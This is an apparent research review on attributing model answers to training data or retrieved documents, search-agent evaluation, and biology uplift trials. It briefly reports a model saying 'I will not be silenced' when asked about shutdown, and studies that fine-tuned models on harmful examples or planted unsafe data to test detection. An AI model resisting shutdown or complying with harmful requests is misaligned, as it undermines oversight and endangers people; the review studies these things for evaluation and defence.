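Individual examples can look more convincing than the averages. STRIDE traced a false home address that a model gave for a celebrity to training examples that answered the same question with other made-up addresses, so the model seems to have learned to invent one. But when a small model said it had inner experiences, the examples STRIDE ranked highest were about a child's safety abroad and online markets for illegal guns. And when a model completed a sentence about humans trying to shut it down with "I will not be silenced", the top document was advice for federal contractors on a US government shutdown. That could be a real influence through the word "shutdown" or an error, and only retraining without the document would settle which.

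### Influential documents often don't state the answer

A natural guess is that a factual answer comes from the training documents that state the fact. Chang and colleagues tested this with 5,415 facts, such as which country Carleton College is in. They retrieved ten passages for each fact from the 8-billion-weight model's training data, using TrackStar and two ordinary search methods: BM25, a long-established formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, and Gecko, which compares texts by meaning.

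They then had a separate language model judge whether each passage stated the fact. To measure a passage's influence, they gave the finished model one more training step on that passage alone and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
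| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Word matching was much better at finding passages that state a fact, while TrackStar was better at finding passages that change the answer. In a second experiment, training on a Wikipedia sentence already labelled as stating the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for a sentence that TrackStar chose.

Some passages influenced an answer without stating it. Many of these made the answer more likely in general, and 62% of TrackStar's choices contained at least part of the answer's name. For example, the model wrongly said that *Présent* was in English, and one of the top passages repeated the sentence "Sorry, this entry is only available in English and All Languages". Other passages supported a guess from a name. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the top passage was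 about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. A few passages supplied one step of an inference. For a question about a man's native language, one passage said that he was born in Amsterdam. Others looked like errors. The top passage for the city where Cadillac was founded was an advertisement for a podcast about comics and 1990s nostalgia.

The method can also help explain wrong answers. The model got 1,592 of the facts wrong, and for 28.5% of these, TrackStar found training passages that supported the model's answer. Many of these answers were not really mistakes. For instance, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor where the test expected "comedian". For the other wrong answers, most of the passages TrackStar found matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests that the model was guessing.

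The main result needs careful interpretation because the test of influence is close to what TrackStar calculates. A single training step on a passage changes the answer roughly in proportion to how well the passage's gradient matches the answer's, so a method that looks for matching gradients should do well. The test also starts from a finished model. If the model learned a fact thoroughly early in training, training on another statement of it now has almost no effect, even though the early documents could have been essential. The experiment therefore gives good evidence about what would influence the model next, but weaker evidence about what originally caused its answers.

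A similar test on smaller models gave a different result, with BM25 beating TrackStar. Berdoz and colleagues trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on Wikipedia abstracts and had them generate whole sentences. A training step on BM25's ten best passages changed a sentence's probability by 57% on average, compared with 77.7% for their own method and 8.9% for TrackStar, which was almost the same as for ten random passages. The setup may have favored BM25, because they ran TrackStar without its adjustment for what the queries have in common, and a generated sentence gives BM25 more words to match than a one-word answer does. Still, the advantage of gradients over word matching evidently depends on the model and the task.

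Berdoz and colleagues also retrained models of old books after removing up to 100 passages, or 0.6% of the training data. Removing the passages chosen by their own method damaged the model's predictions more than removing those chosen by BM25, Gecko or TrackStar. This is more direct evidence that the most influential texts aren't simply the most similar ones, but the test covered only four generated sentences.

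Chang and colleagues found that the gap between the documents that influence an answer and those that state it narrowed as models got larger and trained for longer. They explain that better models rely more on documents that state the facts. If so, attribution for factual questions may become easier to interpret in larger models.

An answer that a model reaches by reasoning, however, may not appear in any training document. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) compared factual questions with simple mathematical ones. The most influential documents for a factual question often contained the answer, while those for a mathematical question usually did not, but often showed how to solve the same kind of problem using formulas or code. The study used fewer than 100 queries and a small sample of the training data, so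 it could have missed documents that did contain the answers. The result is still plausible, because a model that has learned a method doesn't need to have seen each answer.

### Why influence functions often fail

Influence functions can also fail when the right documents seem obvious. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two open models with 7 billion weights on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones. This made the models comply with about 90% of harmful requests. They then checked whether each attribution method ranked a harmful example first when explaining a harmful answer.

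When half the training examples were harmful, three versions of the influence function traced harmful outputs to harmful examples in 82.5–95% of cases. When only 8% were harmful, their success rate fell to 0.1–7.3% for Llama 2 and 10–21.2% for Mistral. Picking an example at random would have succeeded 8% of the time. One method once traced instructions for insider trading to a harmless example about recycling paper. A much simpler method, comparing the model's hidden states for the output and the training example, succeeded at least 96% of the time.

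Li and colleagues offer three explanations. The approximate Hessian contributed so little that leaving it out barely changed the results. The scores also fluctuated during fine-tuning, so they depended on when the researchers stopped. Finally, they argue that changes in the weights don't reliably indicate changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful examples moved the weights as far as fine-tuning on harmless ones, but only the harmful examples made the model unsafe.

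This last argument is weaker than it looks, because the influence formula uses the direction of a change as well as its size, and two changes of the same size in different directions can have very different effects. The experiment also relies on an assumption about which examples were responsible. Models trained only on the harmless examples stayed safe, so the harmful ones must have caused the change as a group, but nobody removed them one at a time to measure their individual effects.

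Comparing hidden states can fail when similar texts teach a model opposite things. Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations. They then made the task harder by adding safe refusals of harmful requests, which resemble the unsafe examples in topic and style. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on a scale where 1 is perfect. WildGuard, included for comparison, classifies text as harmful or harmless without measuring its influence on the model.

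| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state similarity | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS (gradients) | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |

Both attribution methods often confused refusals with harmful answers. A refusal in the training data should make a model less likely to give a harmful answer, so a method that measured causes reliably would distinguish the two.

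No method was best on all of the researchers' tasks, and alternatives that needed less compute often did as well as attribution. On one task, however, comparing gradients clearly beat BM25, which matches words. The researchers trained models on facts in which they had replaced some names with related but wrong ones, such as "Google" for "Microsoft", so that BM25 could no longer rely on shared words. BM25 then found 31% of the supporting documents in its top 50, while comparing gradients found 63%. Comparing hidden states did equally well with the largest model.

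Word matching beats gradients on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, argue that nobody could tell why, because the benchmarks differed in too many ways at once. They built a test in which they could change one property at a time. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value. No other training data could contain these facts, so they knew exactly which documents the model had learned each one from.

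A gradient method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but less than 10% when each fact appeared in 50 differently worded documents. The Hessian approximation that Grosse and colleagues had used fell from 70% to 45%. When the researchers added irrelevant documents in the same format as the question, TRAK found almost nothing. BM25 did well throughout, but mainly because each invented function had a unique name.

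Looking at individual tokens, they found that only a few in each document carried the evidence, and that the standard loss gave those tokens too little influence. If a model gives a token the probability *p*, the gradient of the standard loss is

∇(−ln p) = (1 − p) × ∇(−ln [p / (1 − p)])

The loss on the right uses the token's odds instead of its probability. The two gradients point in the same direction, but the standard one includes the factor 1 − p. If the model has learned a fact well and predicts its key word with 99% confidence, this factor is 0.01. For an unimportant word predicted with 20% confidence, it is 0.8. The better the model has learned the fact, the less the key word contributes to the document's score, and averaging over the whole document almost completely hides that contribution.

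Yu and colleagues therefore switched to a loss based on the odds and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one setting, with 50 documents per fact and added distractors, a basic gradient method found 1% of the right documents before these changes. It found 35% with only the new loss, 30% with only the token limit (the top ten), and 100% with both. Averaged across all the settings, the two changes improved six methods by 35 to 72 percentage points.

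These gains come from artificial facts with one-token answers, but the researchers also tested the new loss on an existing set of real facts. They removed the documents that each method ranked highest, retrained the model and measured how much its accuracy fell. With the new loss, the drop for TRAK rose from 8% to 40%. With both changes, the drop for the Hessian approximation rose from 30% to 46%, though counting only the top tokens made little difference in this test. The larger drops show that the methods were finding more of the documents the answers depended on.

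In the earlier comparison between influence and word matching, some documents that state a fact may therefore have scored low because the model had already learned the fact, not because they played no part in teaching it. Chang and colleagues' figures of 2.11% and 0.83% don't depend on this error, since they measure the effect of a further training step, but that effect is also smaller when the model already knows the fact. Some documents still influence an answer without stating it, but their share of the total may be smaller than gradient scores suggest.

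### Matching the words of an answer

A simpler way to connect an answer to the training data is to search the data for the answer's wording. OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, does this for the institute's OLMo models, whose training data is public. It finds long stretches of a response that also appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. It needs no gradients or retraining, and can search trillions of tokens within seconds.

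A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the answer depended on the matching document. The same words may appear in thousands of other documents, or the model might have written them anyway because they are a common phrase. A search for wording also misses influential documents that are worded differently, such as code from which a model learns how to do a calculation.

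Dagli and colleagues showed the difference by planting copies of mathematics problems in a model's fine-tuning data. The model memorised only some of them. AirRep, which compares texts without using the model itself, found the planted copy for 89.8% of the memorised problems and 94.2% of the others, so its results did not indicate whether a copy had affected the model. LoGRA, which uses the model's gradients, found fewer copies (62.1%). Adding STRIDE's results raised that to 74.2%.

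A word search may be enough to show whether a passage is original or whether any training document supports a claim. Finding out which documents to remove to change an answer requires evidence about causes, and the strongest test is still to remove them and train the model again. Both approaches require access to the training data, and gradient methods also need the weights, so outsiders can't apply them to most commercial models. Some researchers are instead designing models that record where their knowledge comes from, so that nobody would have to reconstruct it afterwards.

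## When a model can search, does it answer from the documents or from memory?

The effect of a document in the context is much easier to test than the effect of a training document. A researcher can delete or rewrite a retrieved page and ask the same question again within seconds, without retraining the model.

### Tests that separate memory from documents

Researchers usually start with a closed-book baseline, the model's score without documents. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) compared ways of organising searches and needed a model to write the final answers. Without documents, a DeepSeek model gave exactly the expected answer to 36.7% of the 3,869 test questions, and Qwen3-32B to 18.6%. The researchers chose Qwen, which still needed no search for some questions, because DeepSeek could answer so many from memory that its score would have been a poor measure of the searches.

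The difference between a model's open-book and closed-book scores doesn't measure how much it relies on documents. Suppose models A and B each answer 40 of 100 questions correctly without documents and 70 with them. The documents contain the answers to those 70 questions, including the 40 that the models remember. Model A answers from memory whenever it can and uses the documents for the rest, while model B always copies from the documents. Both scores rise by 30, but if a researcher changes the answer in every document to a false one, model A still answers 40 questions correctly and model B answers none.

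| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without documents | 40 | 40 |
| Correct with documents | 70 | 70 |
| Difference | 30 | 30 |
| Correct answers taken from documents | 30 | 70 |
| Correct when the documents are false | 40 | 0 |

Subtracting a model's score without documents from its score with them measures how much the documents improve the score, but not how many answers the model takes from them. Suppose models A and B both score 40 out of 100 without documents and 70 with them. The difference is 30 points for both, even if A took 30 of its 70 correct answers from the documents and B took all 70. The difference can also hide errors that the documents cause. If documents helped a third model with 45 questions and misled it on 15 that it would otherwise have got right, its score would also rise from 40 to 70. A score with documents can also rise because the test's answers have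 leaked onto the web.

Removing the documents would not distinguish A from B, because both would go back to 40. Removal shows whether the model needed a document, so it works best for questions the model can't answer from memory. *ContextCite* (2024) uses removal to find which sources in a long context led to a statement. The method removes different combinations of sources, records how the probability of the statement changes, and fits a simple model that predicts the effect of removing each source. It beat the alternatives with as few as 32 combinations.

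Replacing the correct answer in the documents with a false one shows whether a model is answering from the documents or from memory. *DeepStress* (2026) applied this test to search agents by giving them only documents with errors. The agents still answered many questions correctly on HotpotQA, an older set of multi-step questions about Wikipedia, so they must have known those answers already. The paper recommends against using HotpotQA to evaluate search agents without a closed-book baseline. One weakness of the replacement test is that a model may reject a false document because it is implausible, not because the model prefers its memory in general.

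Researchers can also ask about events after the training cut-off. If the weights can't contain the answer, a correct response must come from the documents, an inference or a guess.

### Reading the source from a model's activations

These tests all change what the model receives. Brink and colleagues instead tried to identify the source of a single answer from the model's activations, the numbers it calculates as it writes. To get examples with only one possible source, they took names from Wikipedia passages and checked which ones the model already knew. They deleted the known names from their passages, so that the model had to remember them, and left the unknown ones in, so that it had to read them. They then trained a simple classifier on the activations to distinguish the two cases.

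For three models with seven to eight billion weights, the classifier scored between 0.91 and 0.96 on new passages, where 1 is perfect. Classifiers given only the text scored about 0.66, so the wording was enough to identify some of the answers but not most. The main classifier also needed no examples of documents that contradicted the model's memory.

The researchers also paired facts that the model knew with unrelated passages. The classifier attributed 92% of these answers to memory, so it was not simply detecting that a passage was present. But when the unrelated passage contained the words of the answer, the classifier's score fell to 0.72. When memory and a relevant passage could each have supplied the answer, the classifier attributed 87.1% of answers to the passage. This suggests that the models behaved more like Model B than Model A, but nobody knows the true source of those answers,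 and the classifier may have been responding partly to the answer's presence in the passage.

Relying on an irrelevant passage when the model needed its memory raised the error rate by up to about 70%, and relying on memory when it needed the passage raised the rate by about 30%. Many answers were still wrong even when the model used the right source. The method requires access to the activations and a new classifier for each model, and it works best when the answer is a name.

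Researchers may be able to read a signal that the model doesn't use to choose between sources. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) tests for this by swapping activations between prompts that present the same false claim with high or low authority, then checking whether the answer changes. Whether the signal affects the choice matters more for controlling a model than for identifying its sources, because a signal can reliably indicate the source without causing the choice.

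### When a document contradicts the model

Studies of what models do when a document contradicts their memory have reached very different conclusions. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares two of them. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced names in passages with incorrect ones, and models kept their original answers about 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support a different answer, and models accepted the passage's answer about 96% of the time.

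Jeripity Venkata argues that such results differ because researchers tested different situations. A model may see a document on its own, see it after giving an answer, or be told which source to use. In a test of this explanation, five models answered 450 questions, mostly about creative works, and saw a one-sentence document with a false answer to each. For example, the sentence might name David Nutter as the director of a film that Gus Trikonis directed. The table shows how often each model repeated the false answer. The last column covers 100 of the questions.

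| Model | Document alone | After answering, obscure facts | After answering, well-known facts | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

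When told to use only the document, all five models repeated the false answer every time, so this instruction had the largest effect in the experiment. The way a model was reminded of its earlier answer also mattered. GPT-5.5 repeated the false answer 98.2% of the time when the user told it what it had said before, but 84.0% when its earlier answer appeared as its own turn in the conversation.

A model that repeats the document might still give its original answer without it. Someone who supplies a sentence and then asks a question about it may well want the answer in the sentence. The models' original answers were also often wrong, with closed-book accuracy between 40% and 62%.

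The experiment supports only part of the proposed reconciliation. It shows that earlier answers and instructions can change the result, but the 2021 and 2024 studies both count as tests of a document on its own. Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap between their results to the quality of the passages, which the experiment did not vary. The two studies also used different models, which could explain some of the gap.

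In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026) varied how plausible the documents were. They used questions with more than one acceptable answer and first found out which answer each model favoured. One favoured answer was that boulders caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. They then supplied a passage that agreed with the model's answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly, for example by blaming the grooves on an alien dance party.

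When GPT-5.2 was told to answer from its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an absurd one and 33.7% with a plausible one. This supports the idea that document quality matters, and shows that telling a model to use its own knowledge may not be enough to make it do so. GPT-5.5 resisted false documents much better in Jeripity Venkata's test, but those documents were single sentences, and the instruction warned that they might contain errors. In contrast, Sun and colleagues' plausible passages gave real support for a defensible answer.

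Conflict between a passage and a model's own knowledge had little effect when the model only had to copy a sentence from the passage. When models had to answer from the passage, their own knowledge interfered, and GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with an absurd passage than with one that agreed with its knowledge. Repeating the passage several times made models follow it more closely, which helped on tasks that depended on the passage. But repetition also skewed their errors when they received passages supporting two different answers and should have reported both. When the passage for the answer they had not originally favoured was repeated, the share of errors in which they gave only that answer rose from 23% to 48%. A search that returns many copies of one claim could have a similar effect.

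Memory can also interfere when a model grades other answers. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a passage recommends treating toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil. The question was whether toothache can be treated at home. The response gave the expected answer, "yes", but GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. On a sample of 50 responses, GPT-4o agreed with a human grader less often than two humans agreed with each other.

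### Why models keep some facts and give up others

Most of the models in Jeripity Venkata's experiment kept their answers more often for well-known facts than for obscure ones. *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines which features of training data produce this behaviour. The researchers trained small models from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people, then tested whether the models could recall facts about these people, read facts about new people from the context, and choose between memory and context when the two conflicted.

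| Training documents | Can it read facts about new people? | Which source does it follow in a conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Each fact appears once | No | Memory |
| Each fact appears twice | Yes | Context |
| Twice, with 1% of first mentions altered | 31.5% accuracy | Memory |
| The same, but some people appear far more often than others | 84.0% accuracy | Memory for common people, context for rare ones |

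A model has to recall a fact from memory to predict its first mention in a document, but it can copy later mentions from the context, so repetition trains it to use the context. If the first mention is always correct, however, the model learns to follow the context even when it has memorized the fact well.

Altering 1% of the first mentions makes copying slightly unreliable, so once the model can recall a fact with more than 99% accuracy, recall predicts it better. But a model that has memorised everyone in its training data gains little from using the context, and it gets worse at reading about new people. Including rare people prevents much of this decline because the model never learns them well enough to stop relying on the context. When frequencies were uneven but the 1% of errors was absent, models mostly followed the context, however confident they were in their memory.

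Developers often try to remove repetition and errors from training data, but Kim and colleagues warn that removing too much could make models worse at balancing context against memory. Their main experiments used artificial data and small models, but they found a similar sequence in Pythia, an open model family with copies saved throughout training. Pythia models first learned to follow the context and later tended to answer from memory instead.

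Post-training can reverse that preference. When its memory and the context conflicted, the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model followed its memory 86.8% of the time and the context 5.3%. After training on examples of following instructions, it followed its memory 18.3% of the time and the context 77.7%. OLMo 7B changed in the same direction, but by less. This may be why the commercial models in Jeripity Venkata's experiment, which have all had such training, nearly always followed a document presented on its own. Kim and colleagues suggest that developers could choose how much a model relies on each source. For example, they could include more errors in the post-training contexts for a system that searches the open web, and fewer for one that uses a carefully checked legal database.

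### No clean division inside the network

If separate parts of a network supplied remembered and retrieved facts, researchers could tell where an answer came from by checking which parts were active. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) proposed a similar division among attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. It identified "memory heads" and "context heads", and reported that switching off the memory heads made models use the context more, and vice versa.

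Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the same attention head can favor the answer from memory with one prompt and the answer from the supplied text with another. They gave Google's Gemma 2B false information about capital cities, either in one sentence or in a coherent paragraph. Switching off one head raised the probability of the false answer by 0.13 with the sentence but lowered it by 0.17 with the paragraph. Two of the four most influential heads reversed their effect in this way.

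Combining changes that worked individually did not always help either. With the coherent paragraph, the model gave the remembered answer a probability of 3%. Changing the most useful head raised it to 12%, and changing the top three raised it to 24%, but changing the top ten raised it to only 14%. Li and colleagues explain that a head's effect depends on what it receives from earlier layers, and the other changes alter that input. Their own method runs the model twice, saving the outputs of a few reliable heads in the first run and adding scaled copies of them in the second. It steered models towards either source more consistently than the earlier method.

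These results don't rule out detecting the source from the activations as a whole. Brink and colleagues' classifier combined information from many layers and did better than one that used only the last layer.

### The same model with a different search tool

A search agent's score depends on the search tool as well as the model. BrowseComp, a common test for search agents, has 1,266 questions whose answers are deliberately hard to find on the web. The web changes constantly, and commercial search engines do not reveal how they rank pages, so a score can change even if the model does not.

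*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaced the live web with a fixed corpus of 100,195 documents for 830 of the questions. People checked that the corpus contained the evidence for each answer, and the researchers added many documents that looked relevant but did not help. With the corpus fixed, they could change only the retriever, the software that selects documents for each query. They compared BM25, which matches words, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which compares meanings. They also gave two models all the evidence without a search.

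| Model | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | All evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 83.3% |

GPT-5's score rose by 14 points when a better retriever replaced BM25, with no change to the model's weights. Its searches returned 79% of the evidence documents, up from 62% with BM25, even though it made slightly fewer searches. GPT-4.1 beat Qwen3-32B by 25 points when both searched with the better retriever, but by only 10 when both had all the evidence. Much of the gap therefore came from finding the evidence rather than understanding it.

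Chen and colleagues isolate the contribution of the retriever, but not that of the model's memory. An answer GPT-5 already knew could count as correct with either retriever, as the 40 remembered answers did in the example with 100 questions.

### Searching for an answer or checking a guess

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines how much these agents depend on what they already know. Without any tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly at least once in four attempts. Allowing four attempts raises this figure. If the attempts were independent, an average success rate of about 14% per attempt would be enough to reach it. Still, a model that could answer none of the questions from memory would almost never get one right.

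The researchers then let six models search the BrowseComp-Plus corpus after removing every document that supported a correct answer. The models' average score was 6.2%, down from 26.1% without search. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. The models evidently failed to give many answers that they could have produced from memory.

*LiveBrowseComp* interprets this as a sign that agents guess from memory, then search to confirm the guess. The result fits that explanation, but it also shows how much the documents influenced the final answers, since the models abandoned correct guesses when they found no support. Part of the drop may come from the instructions, which were to make a best guess in the closed-book prompt and to investigate rigorously using several sources in the search prompt.

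The agents' queries give more direct evidence of guessing. In more than half of them, the key information had first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a search result. When a search returned supporting evidence, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. However, a model may have inferred the information in its reasoning from earlier results instead of recalling it from memory.

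*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) shows that guessing is rarely enough. It compared six agents on BrowseComp-Plus and found 366 questions for which some agents retrieved a document containing the answer and others did not. The agents that retrieved one were right 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%. The paper notes that the successful agents' own knowledge may still have helped them write better queries. If an agent guesses a name, searches for it and finds a page that confirms the guess, it has used both memory and documents, and it could fail without either one.

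An agent can settle on an answer before finding the page it cites, so citations don't show whether the answer came from the documents or from memory. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that about one in seven citations was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. Three search agents, trained from an ordinary model by rewarding correct answers, cited no more faithfully than that model, and one did slightly worse.

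If agents often start from a guess, they should do worse on questions where they have nothing to guess from. *LiveBrowseComp* tests this with 335 new questions, each of which depends on at least one fact published in the previous 90 days. The researchers excluded widely reported events and checked that older sources could not replace the recent ones. The answer itself can be older. For example, one question starts from a software vulnerability disclosed in 2026 and leads to a similar one in an email marketing tool. The answer is the year of that second vulnerability, 2020.

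On the new questions, all 11 models scored below 2% without search. With search, they scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper describes the drop as 25 to 40 points, but its results for individual models show drops of 14 to 36 points, with nine of the 11 between 27 and 36. The models' ranking also changed. DeepSeek v3.2 was last on BrowseComp and sixth on the new questions.

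The new questions could be harder, so the researchers gave both sets to people, who solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones. This makes greater difficulty a less likely explanation for the drop, but doesn't rule it out, because the agents all used the same search service, which may cover recent and obscure pages poorly, and the people may have searched in other ways. The drop is good evidence that memory helps agents on BrowseComp, but it doesn't show exactly how much.

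A test like this also goes out of date quickly. *LiveBrowseComp* appeared in May 2026, before the June cut-off of Claude Fable 5.2, so that model's training data may already contain the facts that were new when the researchers wrote the questions. Anyone using the same 335 questions to test how well that model searches would first need to run a new closed-book baseline.

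## Should a dangerous-capability test measure the model alone or with its search tools?

AI developers and governments run dangerous-capability tests to find out whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon. Test designers have to decide whether to let the model search the web. If they do, the score combines what the model learned in training with what it found online, but testing without search may miss much of what the product can do for its users.

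### Weights, systems and people

A closed-book test matters most when a developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then run the model offline. The developer can't see what users ask and can't withdraw the model later. A high closed-book score shows that the model can help even without internet access. A low score offers limited reassurance, because a different prompt may bring out facts that the model didn't state. People who have the weights can also connect the model to a search tool or give it documents, even if the developer filtered hazardous text out of the training data.

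A hosted assistant runs on the developer's computers, and users reach it over the internet. If the assistant comes with search, testers should use the same search tool, instructions and safeguards as the product.

Whether to release a model also depends on what people could do without it. To find out, testers have to give the same task to people with and without the model.

| What the tester wants to know | Test | Situation it fits |
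|---|---|---|
| What the weights hold | Model alone, no search | Downloaded weights used offline |
| What the system can do | Model with its search tools | Hosted assistant |
| What people gain | People with the model against people with only the internet | Decision about release |

### How to calculate uplift

Researchers call what people gain from a model uplift. The simplest measure is a difference between two success rates:

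uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

Both groups should otherwise have the same resources, which usually means the internet.

Suppose a tester writes 100 questions about handling dangerous chemicals, and a model answers 90 correctly without search. The tester then gives the questions to two groups of novices. The group with only the internet gets 91% right, because most of the answers are in textbooks and safety manuals. The group that also has the model gets 93%. The uplift from the model is 2 percentage points, although it scored 90% from its weights alone.

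A model with a low closed-book score can provide much more uplift than one with a higher score. On a harder set of questions, a model might answer only 30% correctly from memory but be very good at finding and explaining documents. If novices score 40% with the internet alone and 70% when they add this model and its search tool, the uplift is 30 percentage points. A closed-book test would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

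Whether a 2-point uplift is small depends on the task and on how many people attempt it. If 1,000 people tried, about 20 more would succeed. The comparison group also matters, because a tester who compares each new model only with the previous one could record ten seemingly minor gains of 2 points while the total rose by 20.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term, partly because the word implies an improvement. The evidence doesn't always support that, and a model can also make people worse at a task.

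Studies often report a ratio instead of a difference, which can be confusing. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which covers models released up to October 2025, describes a study in which non-experts wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible set, compared with those who had only the internet. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean 54% with the model, an uplift of 34 percentage points. If 2% had succeeded, it would mean about 9%, an uplift of 7 points. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported the result as "almost five times more likely", which is roughly right only if success was rare in the internet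 group.

### Does it matter if the information is already public?

One argument against worrying about closed-book scores is that models learn mostly from public text. If a model only repeats published papers, anyone could have read them instead, so the model adds no danger.

The usual reply is that the hard part is using the literature, not getting access to it. A novice has to find the relevant paper among thousands, choose a method that suits the materials at hand, adapt it, and notice when something has gone wrong. A model that does these things provides help that the paper alone does not.

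An uplift trial directly tests whether public information is enough, because the comparison group already has the public internet. If it were enough, adding a model would make no difference.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial, using eight sets of biology tasks that people can do at a computer. Ten people without a science background answered most of the written questions, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47 people with scientific training but little experience of biology experiments did the programming and design tasks, usually one each. Participants had plenty of time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The models included OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from midway through the trial, Claude Opus 4.

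Overall, the models raised accuracy from about 5% to a little over 17%, a gain of roughly 12 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about three and a half. The table gives average scores for some of the tasks.

| Task | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting questions | 5.1% | 27.7% |
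| Questions about human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| A biology programming task | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| A virology design task, with the key paper supplied | 58.2% | 53.4% |

On the troubleshooting questions, novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet. The experts scored 22.2%, though they had just 15 to 30 minutes per question. These results are strong evidence that models add something to public information, at least for work on a computer.

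The design task was the only one of the eight where models didn't help. The researchers had given every participant the published paper on which the task was based, so nobody had to find it. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is why the uplift disappeared. If they are right, much of the models' value elsewhere may have come from locating the right source, and the models did little to help people interpret a paper they already had. However, this is only one task, the researchers accidentally left out a required part of the participants' instructions, and the models sometimes refused to help.

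Other evidence from the trial suggests that models do more than find documents. When asked which kind of help was most useful, 35% of participants chose explanations of concepts and 25% chose finding information. In an automated analysis of their responses, correcting major errors explained the higher scores better than either of these.

The trial can't show how much of the uplift came from the models' weights. Participants with models could also use Gemini Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, up to once an hour. To measure that, the researchers would have needed another group whose models had no search tool.

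The novices using models often scored lower than the models did alone. On one set of molecular biology questions, novices with models scored 25.3%, while the best model alone scored 49.2%. Testing a model alone can therefore overstate how much it helps people, since users may ignore good advice or fail to ask for it. But on biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult expert-written questions, novices with models scored 27.8%, higher than the best model's 21.1%.

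### A trial in a real laboratory

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, notes that o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But this doesn't show that a novice could use o3 to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do, because answering questions about an experiment is easier than doing one.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on tasks that represented steps in producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers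 told them the goal of each task but not how to reach it.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%), an uplift of −1.4 percentage points. The P value was 0.759, meaning that if the models had no effect, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the model group about 76% of the time.

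The trial found no evidence of uplift on its main measure, but with only nine successes it could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. They later calculated that, with so few people finishing, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by about three quarters to models more than doubling it.

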